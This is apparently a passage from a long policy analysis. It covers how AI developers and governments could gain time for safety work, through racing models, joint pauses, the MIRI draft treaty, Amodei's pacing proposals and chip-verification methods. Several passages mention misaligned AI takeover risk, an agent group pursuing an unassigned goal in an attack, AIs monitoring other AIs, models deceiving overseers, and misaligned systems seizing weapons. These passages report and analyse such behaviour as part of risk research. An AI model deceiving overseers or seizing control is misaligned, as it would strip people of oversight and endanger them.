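| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Slowing rivals, then using the longer lead |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | Slowing oneself |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little | Speeding safety with the staff and chips it can get |
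| E | Almost nobody | None | No plan for safety work; advocates try to raise political will |

Only Plan C gets its time from an existing lead. A company can't stretch nine months into ten years by being more willing to slow down, because the date its rival catches up sets the limit. Plan A removes that limit by getting the rival to slow down too, and Plan B pushes the date back. The ten years in Plan A are therefore not a reason to protect a company's lead, which can't provide that much time.

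Greenblatt put the takeover risk at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. The fall from 45% to 7% can't be attributed to Plan A's ten years alone, because Plan A would also bring far more safety staff, stronger security and governments that take the danger seriously, and Greenblatt's figures do not separate these effects. Comparing D with E better isolates the effect of safety work, because neither plan gains much time. In Plan D, perhaps ten people at each company are trying to put safety measures in place, and the risk is still 30 percentage points lower than in Plan E. On these estimates, a modest effort to speed up safety work greatly reduces the risk even if nobody slows down.

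Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A. The estimates that accompanied *AI 2040* in July 2026 put the takeover risk at about 19% under Plan A and still about 45% under Plan D. Getting the risk down to 7% would take a nearly ideal version of Plan A. By these estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan A removes 26 percentage points of risk, down from 38. These are one researcher's judgments, and a revision this large within a year is a good reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

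According to Timewell, *AI 2040* gives Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening and considers Plan D, in which companies race at full speed, the most likely at 25% to 50%. Greenblatt originally concluded that most effort should go into making Plans C and D work better, and that much depends on the people who run and staff AI companies.

### How would a responsible company spend its lead?

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen worked out Plan C in detail in an alignment roadmap for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. They assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its nearest competitor. Its leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but they still lean toward proceeding and will take large risks to win. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to behave much less reasonably. Even with this company in the lead, they think takeover by misaligned AI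 is arguably the most likely outcome, because a few months is so little time.

The company trains stronger models until they can do most of the remaining safety work. Then it stops and spends most of its lead making those models trustworthy enough to take over that work. It keeps the rest of the lead in reserve because the AI systems will also need time before a competitor arrives. In the two-developer example, A might use four months of its lead to slow down and keep two in reserve. It would then cross the dangerous level in month 28 with a safety margin of −8 months, compared with the −6 it could reach by using its whole lead to slow down.

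A can also lose its reserve gradually. If A's safety measures keep it one-sixth slower than B after the pause, B gains a month on A every six months, and a two-month reserve lasts a year. Safety methods that cause little delay therefore matter even to a company willing to use slower ones, because a competitor that skips the slower methods will eventually pass it.

Greenblatt and Larsen also describe a case, which they call "China match", in which the leader can slow down early and give up almost nothing. Suppose American companies coordinate well with each other but protect their models and methods badly, and Chinese developers advance mostly by using what leaks. Racing ahead would then mainly supply the Americans' rivals with better methods, while slowing down would slow the Chinese developers too, because less would leak. American companies could then advance only as fast as China would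 by itself and have much more time for safety.

Daniel Kokotajlo similarly argues, in an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox, that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States also slows China. Some evidence supports this. Since the second half of 2025, Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index despite having less computing power, and scaling01 lists copying from stronger models as one possible reason. But catching up may just be easier than leading, and Chinese companies may have trained for the kinds of tasks in the index. The comparison also uses the two fastest-growing Chinese companies, which makes China as a whole look faster than it is.

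In Gan's scenario, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability. By Gan's formulas, a leader that followed China match and moved at exactly that speed would never lose first place, but its lead would shrink toward zero, leaving no time for a pause at the end. If the leader moved at twice the follower's own speed and both speeds stayed constant, the lead would settle at a level that allowed a pause of about six and a half months. So a leader that wants both a slow approach and a final pause has to move somewhat faster than China would.

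Bad security also stops being convenient by the final pause, because theft does the most damage during a pause. Companies would need to fix their security before then.

Going slowly isn't enough to make a leader safe. If the leader in Gan's model uses 0.85% of its computing power for capability research, about the least that keeps it in front, and leaves safety research at 5%, the chance of catastrophe is still 72%. If it uses 5% for capability research and 25% for safety, the chance falls to 41%, because the additional safety research more than offsets the faster progress.

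### Does racing for a lead destroy the safety it should pay for?

Suppose A races to build a lead it can use later. It works 1.2 times as fast from the start, so it is due to cross the dangerous level in month 20 instead of month 24, while B still crosses in month 30. A's lead grows from six months to ten. If A then delays by all ten months, it crosses in month 30 with a safety margin of −6 months. But A could have reached the same margin without racing, by delaying for its original six-month lead, because B crosses in month 30 either way.

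Racing would give A ten months, instead of six, with a model close to the dangerous level while it waits, which helps if such models speed up safety work. That is the best case for racing, and it requires B not to react. If B also works 1.2 times as fast, out of fear or because it learns from A's progress, B reaches the dangerous level in month 25. A's lead is then five months, shorter than before the race began. The margin is −11 months even if A uses up the whole lead, and −16 months if A keeps it.

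*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the precautions developers choose. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose.

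If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and the gap *Δ* between it and the runner-up determines its safety. To draw level, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety. Winning would then be worth *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

*s* = *Δ*/*e*

and the leader can be that safe, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to cut corners and overtake it.

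In this model, a larger lead can make the leader safer, and doubling the gap can double the probability that its AI is safe. Enmity lowers that probability. With a gap of 0.3, the leader's AI is safe with probability 30% if enmity is 1, and 60% if enmity is 0.5. If a country doubles its lead by treating its rival as an enemy, and doubles the enmity in the process, it is exactly as safe as before. Racing makes the leader safer only if the gap grows by a larger percentage than the enmity does.

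The paper's formulas also show how the risk depends on the number of teams and on what they know. For *μ* = 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

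More teams make the race more dangerous here because they narrow the gap between the top two. The average gap is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so going from two teams to five cuts it in half. This doesn't hold when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

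The number of real competitors depends on which companies one counts. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. Dozens of companies several months behind put less pressure on the leader than one company that is almost level with it. But having so many makes it more likely that one will make a sudden jump, and a company nobody is watching could overtake the leader even if the leader is well ahead of today's runner-up.

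A leader has to know the size of its lead to use it well for safety, but in the model this knowledge makes teams less safe on average. A team that learns its rival is close behind cuts its precautions, and on average this reduces safety by more than a comfortable leader adds when it learns that it is far ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Modern AI companies publish test scores within days of a release, so they are much closer to the more dangerous case, where teams know each other's capabilities. However, a company that has already committed to a slowdown can use the information to decide how long to wait.

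In the model, teams get their capability by chance and can't work to increase it, so the model leaves out the step that matters most to advocates of racing. It also assumes that a team can be perfectly safe if it gives up enough speed. On the timeline, however, A crosses the dangerous level a year before its safety work would be finished, so a six-month lead is too short whatever precautions A chooses. The model also assumes that teams judge the danger correctly. Teams that underestimate it would cut more corners than the table suggests.

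The argument for staying ahead is stronger when the follower is careless. If B will cross in month 30 and ignore every safety method, A's restraint can't make B's system safe, and the world may be better off if someone more careful already has a powerful system by then. A would then use its lead to protect against B instead of to wait longer. But A's own system has to be safe, and A needs a way to deal with B. Greenblatt and Larsen list four: making safety methods easy enough to use that competitors adopt them, staying ahead of every competitor permanently, getting regulators to stop competitors, or sabotaging competitors. The first requires A to give its safety methods away, and the last could start a war.

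## Does a pause slow oneself, one's rivals or both?

A leader that slows down alone can wait only until its rival catches up. If the rival agrees to wait too, both can take longer, and most proposals for a pause seek such an agreement. Opponents' frequent objection that a pause "only lets China win" is a strong argument against American companies stopping by themselves, but not against an agreement that also stops Chinese companies.

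Advocates of a pause often make the same argument against acting alone. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, published a draft treaty to halt its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that an American pause might buy only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-funded labs near the frontier, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions. The July statement by AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), also asked for an international effort. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan.

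### Who waits in a joint pause?

Some joint pauses can slow the follower much more than others. Suppose a 12-month pause begins in month 12 of the two-developer example, where safety work is ready in month 36.

| Type of pause | A crosses | B crosses | Who leads afterward | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 30 | A, by 6 months | −12 |
| A stops alone | 36 | 30 | B, by 6 months | −6 |
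| Both stop where they are | 36 | 42 | A, by 6 months | 0 |
| Neither may go beyond A's present level | 36 | 36 | Nobody | 0 |
| Both agree to stop, but B cheats | 36 | 30 | B, by 6 months | −6 |

Under a shared ceiling at A's present level, B works at full speed for six months until it reaches the ceiling, then waits for the remaining six. The safety margin is the same as if both had stopped immediately, but A loses its lead. If the agreement collapses within the first six months, it will have slowed only A. A could have gained the same time by pausing alone.

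A leader can have more to lose from a pause than a follower. Carlsmith notes that a pause could in principle freeze everyone in place, but would not be surprised if democratic countries lost some or all of their lead in a real one. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too unwilling to admit this risk, which matters because an authoritarian country that gained the lead might use AI to dominate others permanently. The draft treaty openly lists the American lead among the things that would be given up.

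If B cheats, the joint pause becomes the unilateral pause that the objection describes. A third developer that never signs causes a similar problem more slowly. Scher and colleagues expect an agreement between only the United States and China to fail once the next closest developer catches up, probably in a couple of years. If a developer C in the example would cross in month 48, C wouldn't affect a 12-month pause, but A and B could gain at most 24 months unless C joined them or they slowed it down.

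### When would each side rather hold back?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith argues that it may instead be a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The name comes from a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag.

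Carlsmith's illustrative extinction risks are 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does and 10% if neither rushes. Your choice also depends on how much you care about who leads the surviving world. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a world your country leads has a value of 1 and a world your rival leads has a value of *v*. If neither side rushes, the world order falls somewhere between the two, so we give that surviving world the midpoint value, (1 + *v*)/2. We also assume that each side has an even chance of winning if both rush, and that your rival sees the situation as your mirror image, believing its own AI to be safer.

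| What the two sides do | Value to you if *v* = 0.5 | Value to you if *v* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| You rush, your rival holds back | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| You hold back, your rival rushes | 0.20 | 0 |

If a government values a world led by its rival half as much as one it leads itself, it does better by holding back when its rival holds back (0.675 against 0.50) and by rushing when its rival rushes (0.35 against 0.20), which makes the game a stag hunt. If it values a rival-led world no more than extinction, it does better by rushing in both cases, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With these risks, the game changes from one to the other at *v* = 1/9, so a government would break an agreement that its rival was keeping only if it valued a rival-led world at less than a ninth of its own.

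In the stag hunt, the outcome depends on whether each side trusts the other to hold back. With *v* = 0.5, holding back is the better choice if you think there is more than about a 46% chance that your rival will too. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can therefore be self-fulfilling, because if each government assumes that the other will race, both race, even though neither wanted to. Inspections can help here just by letting each side see that the other has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections have to come with penalties, because each side would gain by cheating even if it knew the other was honest.

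Governments also act on the risks they believe in. If a government thinks all three of Carlsmith's risks are a tenth as large, at 5%, 6% and 1%, the case with *v* = 0.5 becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If it also thinks it has a 70% chance of winning the race, it values the race at about 0.81 and mutual restraint at 0.74, so it would refuse even a treaty that nobody could break. Trump's stated views, that fears about AI are overblown and that the United States should keep its large lead, are close to this case. Advocates would have to convince such a government that the danger is greater before better inspections could persuade it to sign.

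The incentives can also favor holding back more strongly than in a stag hunt. The table assumes that only the winner's AI can cause extinction. If either side's AI can, and the two fail independently, the chance of surviving when both sides rush is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. With *v* = 0.5, rushing against a rushing rival is then worth 0.15, less than the 0.20 from holding back, and each side should hold back whatever the other does. Developers use similar methods, so their systems' failures would probably be related, which would make the benefit of holding back smaller.

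### AI 2040: Plan A

The *AI 2040* scenario relies on the US and Chinese governments both coming to fear the race and on neither having to trust the other. According to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, the two countries first declare their computing power and pause new training runs, then negotiate for a long time before training resumes. China has its own worries about AI, and because it is losing the race, an enforced tie would also improve its position.

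The agreement works mainly through chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, describes three steps:

- The two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make.
- They use customer records and the size of large data centers to find existing chips. The scenario's authors expect them to find 98.5%.
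- They move the chips to licensed data centers, where each country's auditors can watch what the other is doing.

The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. These costs are small by the industry's standards, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

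After the initial pause, Plan A becomes a slowdown. Existing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, train more capable systems under a common ceiling, which both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the companies stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them for alignment research. The systems run in secure data centers with too little bandwidth to copy the models out quickly, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Around 2040, if the research has succeeded, people give AI systems some control over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

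Plan A therefore slows both oneself and one's rivals, and uses much of the time gained to speed up safety work. It also requires companies to publish their training methods and alignment techniques. This lets outside researchers check safety claims, but the leader loses much of what now keeps it ahead.

The plan also has to prepare for the agreement to fail. Friedman's critique cites its authors' own estimate that the agreement has about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same each year, it is about 6% a year, and the agreement has a 72% chance of lasting five years without collapse or serious impairment. Even an agreement that eventually failed would probably gain more time than a single company's lead.

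The agreement would make progress reversible so that neither side could use what it built during the deal to start a new race. 80,000 Hours describes kill switches that let a rival destroy the computing power built since the deal began. The countries could also put new data centers on other countries' territory, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed. But the threat has to be believable, and a government that expected to lose its computing power might try to disable the switches before leaving the agreement.

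Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario assumes the political change that the rest of it depends on. The scenario is presented as a recommendation, and it assumes unusual wisdom only of the American government. But Friedman identifies a real difficulty, because a detailed inspection scheme doesn't give a government that would rather race a reason to sign an agreement.

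Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to allow. Even if American and Chinese auditors agree on every fact about a training run, one government may call it dangerous while the other calls it a useful medical project. Unless the governments have agreed on who decides, either can block the other or withdraw.

### The MIRI draft treaty

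Scher and colleagues want a longer and simpler halt. Their treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Both countries have already built models above the limit, so the treaty would stop new large training runs in both from the first day, though people could keep using existing models.

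The treaty also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s could reach the lower limit in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper one. So inspectors could miss a small project, but it would have to stay hidden for a long time or use many more chips to do anything the treaty bans outright.

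Scher and colleagues add a ban on some AI research, which they regret but consider necessary. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, one H100 chip could do the work that takes 16 today after about two and a half years, and ordinary computers would eventually be dangerous too. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

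The researchers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. They would exempt narrow systems such as self-driving cars. But it's much harder to find a few people with a new idea than a data center that uses as much electricity as a city, and the ban would have to cover people in countries that don't trust each other.

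The treaty slows both main rivals together, and then everyone else. Countries outside it would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions, and finally action to disrupt their projects. The treaty does relatively little to speed up safety work. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AI systems could solve alignment quickly, and say the halt may have to last decades. They would lift it only after alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and experts agreed that the methods worked.

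Plan S in *AI 2040* is a permanent or very long halt. *AI 2040* rejects it mainly because the agreement would be expected to break down and hidden projects to become more dangerous with time, but one of its authors wrote in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion that Plan S might even be better than Plan A. Someone in that discussion also proposed a middle course, "Plan A*", under which governments would tightly restrict chips but let research on methods continue. Its supporter thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That figure depends on how fast methods improve when researchers have fewer chips, which is also the main uncertainty in the other two plans.

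### What does Amodei propose?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies keep training models but advance more slowly, rejecting both a stop and a pause (Amodei, 2026). Amodei gave two reasons for a change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer as it took over more of the work of building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. Amodei warned that a more capable group with similar flaws might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

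Slowing down in 2023 had made little sense to Amodei, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Current models are different, and an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three parts:

- Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this by itself and has since begun working with such evaluators.
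- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while dealing with the problem of checking compliance.

The second part conflicts with competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants the American government to grant an antitrust waiver.

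The first essay says coordinated pacing would give companies time without sacrificing the American lead, which is true only up to a point. If American companies slow down together and China doesn't, they can use up their lead of about seven months, or perhaps wait somewhat longer if Chinese progress depends on theirs. They can't get "an extra year or two" unless export controls lengthen the lead or China slows down as well.

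Amodei wants to slow both American developers and their Chinese rivals. His November 30 follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called for international coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". The plan buys time in all three senses. It slows Chinese developers by restricting their access to chips, slows American ones through common limits, and uses the time for alignment. If China joined, the plan would also be a joint pause, but Chinese leaders might see little reason to join while the United States was holding back their companies.

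The second essay also proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of the frontier. The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. Anthropic itself has promised less. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, it will wait 14 days, as an experiment, and delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

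During the 14 days, Anthropic may not use the model for research that makes future models more capable, but safety researchers can use it, which gives them a head start. Each wait probably delays frontier work by less than 14 days, because capabilities researchers can continue with the previous model. The mathematician and AI-risk writer Olle Häggström supposes that it might take six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous capabilities. The waits would then add up to at most 84 days. Under the proposed law, they could total 12 to 18 months, which is close to the year or two that Amodei wants.

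Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. The first essay seemed to propose slowing to 50, and the second suggests that the real figure is 85. Häggström thinks the driver has to stop. He assumes that nobody can tell where the edge is, whereas Amodei thinks evaluators can learn enough to avoid it. If Häggström is right, even the legal waiting period would only delay a catastrophe.

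Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of the proposed law and with Amodei's answer about China, that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Anthropic also encourages others to race by staying ahead to set an example.

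OpenAI mostly welcomed the first essay. A few days earlier, it had called racing forward at all costs absurd (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed that companies need to pace the frontier and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. He said the change would have a downside but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*). Evaluators don't slow anyone down, but they would let each company check that the other was keeping a later promise to slow down, which matters in a stag hunt.

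In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the companies set the pace at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company might like rules that keep every company in its current position. Amodei's later call for a binding law partly answers this objection, since Congress would then set the pace. Until Congress passes one, Anthropic can change its 14-day rule whenever it likes.

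### How long could a limit on chips last?

Limits on computing power become weaker as methods improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. If the leader stops and a cheat has a share *s* of its computing power, the cheat reaches the leader's level after

*T* = *h* × log₂(1/*s*) months

where *h* is the halving time. A cheat with 10% of the leader's computing power needs about 3.3 halvings. A newer estimate, from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), puts the gains at about sixfold a year, or a halving every 4.6 months.

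| Cheat's share of the leader's computing power | Catches up if the need halves every 8 months | Catches up at sixfold gains a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 months | 15 months |
| 1.5% | 48 months | 28 months |
| 1% | 53 months | 31 months |

If the cheat hides fewer chips, so that its share falls from 10% to 1%, the time it needs only doubles. The halving time is also uncertain. The older estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months, so a cheat with a 10% share would need 17 to 47 months.

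*AI 2040* nevertheless expects a hidden project with the missing 1.5% of chips to need more than a decade. This is longer than the times in the table partly because the table shows when a cheat reaches the level at which the leader stopped, while *AI 2040* estimates when it could reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage. Suppose that takes 100 times as much computing power as the leader's last model, using today's methods. A cheat with 1.5% of the chips then needs 102 months if the computing power required for a given capability halves every 8 months, or 59 months if it falls sixfold each year.

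Better methods may also arrive more slowly during a pause, because researchers have fewer chips for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this link and finds that slower growth in computing power slows progress in methods. In one projection, AI systems that can complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrive seven years later as a result. However, the model's assumptions rule out AI systems that rapidly improve their own software without more chips, and a hidden project would be most dangerous if such systems were possible.

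In the example with a hundredfold gap, the hidden project would need ten years if the halving time were only a little over nine months. If the project only had to catch up with the leader, the halving time would have to be about 20 months for it to take that long. So a decade is plausible if progress slows down and the dangerous level is far away, but today's rates of progress don't guarantee it.

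Plan A also publishes research, so a hidden project would get every new method without having to develop it. Plan A tries to limit this advantage by having the open projects advance mainly by adding chips. One version assumes that a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a tiny share of the fast-growing worldwide total, which is about 200 million in early 2029. Plan A also expects inspectors to get better at finding such a project over the years.

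Given the scale of chip smuggling, 500,000 seems a reasonable figure, but perhaps not a cautious one. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Investigators can look for those chips later, but Nvidia's customer records won't lead them directly to the real owners. An agreement can safely last less time if more chips are missing when it begins.

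Carlsmith is more cautious than *AI 2040*. Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could probably be reasonably confident that nobody would build a catastrophic system for at least a few years, but is much more doubtful about a pause of several decades. The group could lower its limit on computing power as methods improved, but would then have to inspect smaller and smaller computers. Even a three-year pause would be far longer than the current American lead.

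Inspectors also can't check everything equally well. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify some international agreements, but also finds that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. A treaty focused on large data centers avoids most of those obstacles. Research now, including research by AI systems into better verification tools, could make more kinds of agreement possible later.

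### Who decides when to continue?

A pause that is meant to end needs someone to judge whether the next system is safe. Within one country, companies can show their plans to a regulator that doesn't build AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft in a similar way, without making them or passing one manufacturer's secrets to another. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that this could work for AI companies.

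Rival countries may have no neutral judge of whether an AI system is safe. Suppose the United States asks an international agency to approve a new system, and the safety evidence includes the country's most valuable training methods. If some of the agency's staff work for China, openly or secretly, Washington has to assume that Beijing will learn those methods. The methods could also reach a hidden project and shorten the pause. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a leaked method that cuts it in half saves the hidden project eight months.

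The proposals deal with this problem differently. Plan A publishes the research, which removes the secrets but also much of the leader's advantage. The draft treaty bans new frontier work, so the agency has few secrets to review while the ban lasts, though someone will eventually have to approve ending it. Amodei starts with evaluators inside companies in democratic countries, which is easier but leaves out the country that most worries American opponents of a pause. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted evaluation or more neutral third parties might allow some approvals without full disclosure, but neither is proven.

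Whoever enforces a pause may gain dangerous power. Carlsmith worries most about plans that put all frontier work into a single international project, or that rely on one country using AI to become strong enough to enforce the rules on others. The same government or project could then control the most powerful systems and decide who may build more. Monitoring research on methods closely enough to catch every secret project might require surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary".

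Plan A reduces this danger by having each country regulate its own companies and letting several companies reach similar levels. But without a rule for settling disputes, the two largest governments would still make the important decisions. The draft treaty gives a council led by the United States and China authority over chips and research worldwide. Scher and colleagues answer that the present race is worse, because it could leave control of superintelligence to between one and ten people. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman has also warned against AI power ending up in a few hands, but so far the companies hold most of that power.

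Carlsmith's suggested safeguards include several independent oversight bodies, public reporting and clauses that end the agreement's powers after a set time. An expiry date limits abuse, but anyone running a hidden project would also know how long they had to wait. A treaty without one could extend the pause until the safety work is ready, but it could also leave its enforcers in power after the danger has passed.

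## Which kind of time can AI labor buy?

People who hope AI labor will buy time for safety often merge two claims. One is that AI systems can do safety research, so the research finishes sooner. The other is that they can make a slowdown possible, for instance by building the inspection tools that a joint pause needs, which would give researchers more time. In the two-developer example, A crosses the dangerous level in month 24, B crosses it in month 30, and safety work is ready in month 36. Automated safety research would make the safety work ready before month 36, while a slowdown would delay both crossings.

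Alignment research can succeed without giving governments a way to see what others are training, and an inspection device can give them that without making any AI system safer.

### How could AI labor make a slowdown possible?

In a 2024 comment on an Anthropic researcher's safety plan, Greenblatt proposed using huge amounts of AI labor to gain time once AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. People would first make those systems trustworthy. The systems would then have more than three years to work on the remaining problems before anyone had to build something far smarter.

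Greenblatt and Larsen's later roadmap for *AI 2040* treats lead time as something a government can buy. AI labor can make governments willing to give up more for lead time, reduce how much they have to give up, or obtain it directly.

Demonstrations of danger make people more willing to accept the sacrifices of waiting. AI systems could build and run many experiments in which, say, a model deceives the people overseeing it, and Greenblatt also suggested demonstrating the capabilities that would most worry national security officials. A government also gives up less security by waiting if better monitoring lets it see that its rival is waiting too. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, adds that AI systems could negotiate and look for deals that benefit both sides. A country could gain lead time directly by using AI to speed up its industry. Greenblatt and Larsen also list military research, which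 they call obviously dangerous, partly because misaligned AI systems might seize the weapons. Carlsmith expects many small improvements of this kind to matter more than the single decisive act by an AI that older proposals relied on to stop rivals.

A convincing demonstration of the danger can partly make up for imperfect inspections, but even perfect inspections won't get a government to hold back if it sees little danger. In the stag hunt from the previous section, a government that accepts Carlsmith's illustrative risks, and values a rival-led world half as much as its own, should hold back if it is at least 46% confident that its rival will too. If it thinks the risks are only four-fifths as large, it needs to be at least 65% confident. If it thinks they are less than about 59% as large, it would do better by rushing even if it knew that its rival would wait.

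### How would inspectors check an agreement?

Governments first must choose something inspectors can measure. Ideally, inspectors would check whether each AI system is safe, but the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that even developers have trouble verifying many properties of their own models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore uses limits on computing power as a stand-in for limits on danger. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes setting a threshold at the amount of computing power a country would need to break the agreement, and tracking every chip that counts toward it.

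Next, inspectors have to find the chips. Each country declares what it has, and the other compares the declaration with sales records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because a busy network can also delay replies.

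Inspectors then need a record of what the declared chips are doing, and neither country will trust a recording device that contains the other's processors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes passive splitters, which divert some of the light in a data center's optical fibers without using a processor. If the device needs random numbers, the two sides generate them together so neither can choose them. A small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

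To test whether the record is accurate, inspectors repeat some of the computation. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes doing this on several kinds of trusted machine, in case one has a hidden flaw. The system could distinguish training a model from running one, and check that a data center runs only approved models. Repeating a random sample of the computing jobs can be enough. If a country misreports 1% of its jobs, inspectors who repeat 300 of them have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one false report.

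Those checks cover only declared chips, so inspectors also have to search for hidden data centers, using satellite images and other intelligence. If the agreement also restricts research, they have more to look for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such restrictions.

When inspectors find something suspicious, someone has to investigate and decide on a response. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that its methods detect violations but can't enforce the rules by themselves. It also suggests treating export controls as a trial run, because the United States could use the same methods now to find smuggled chips.

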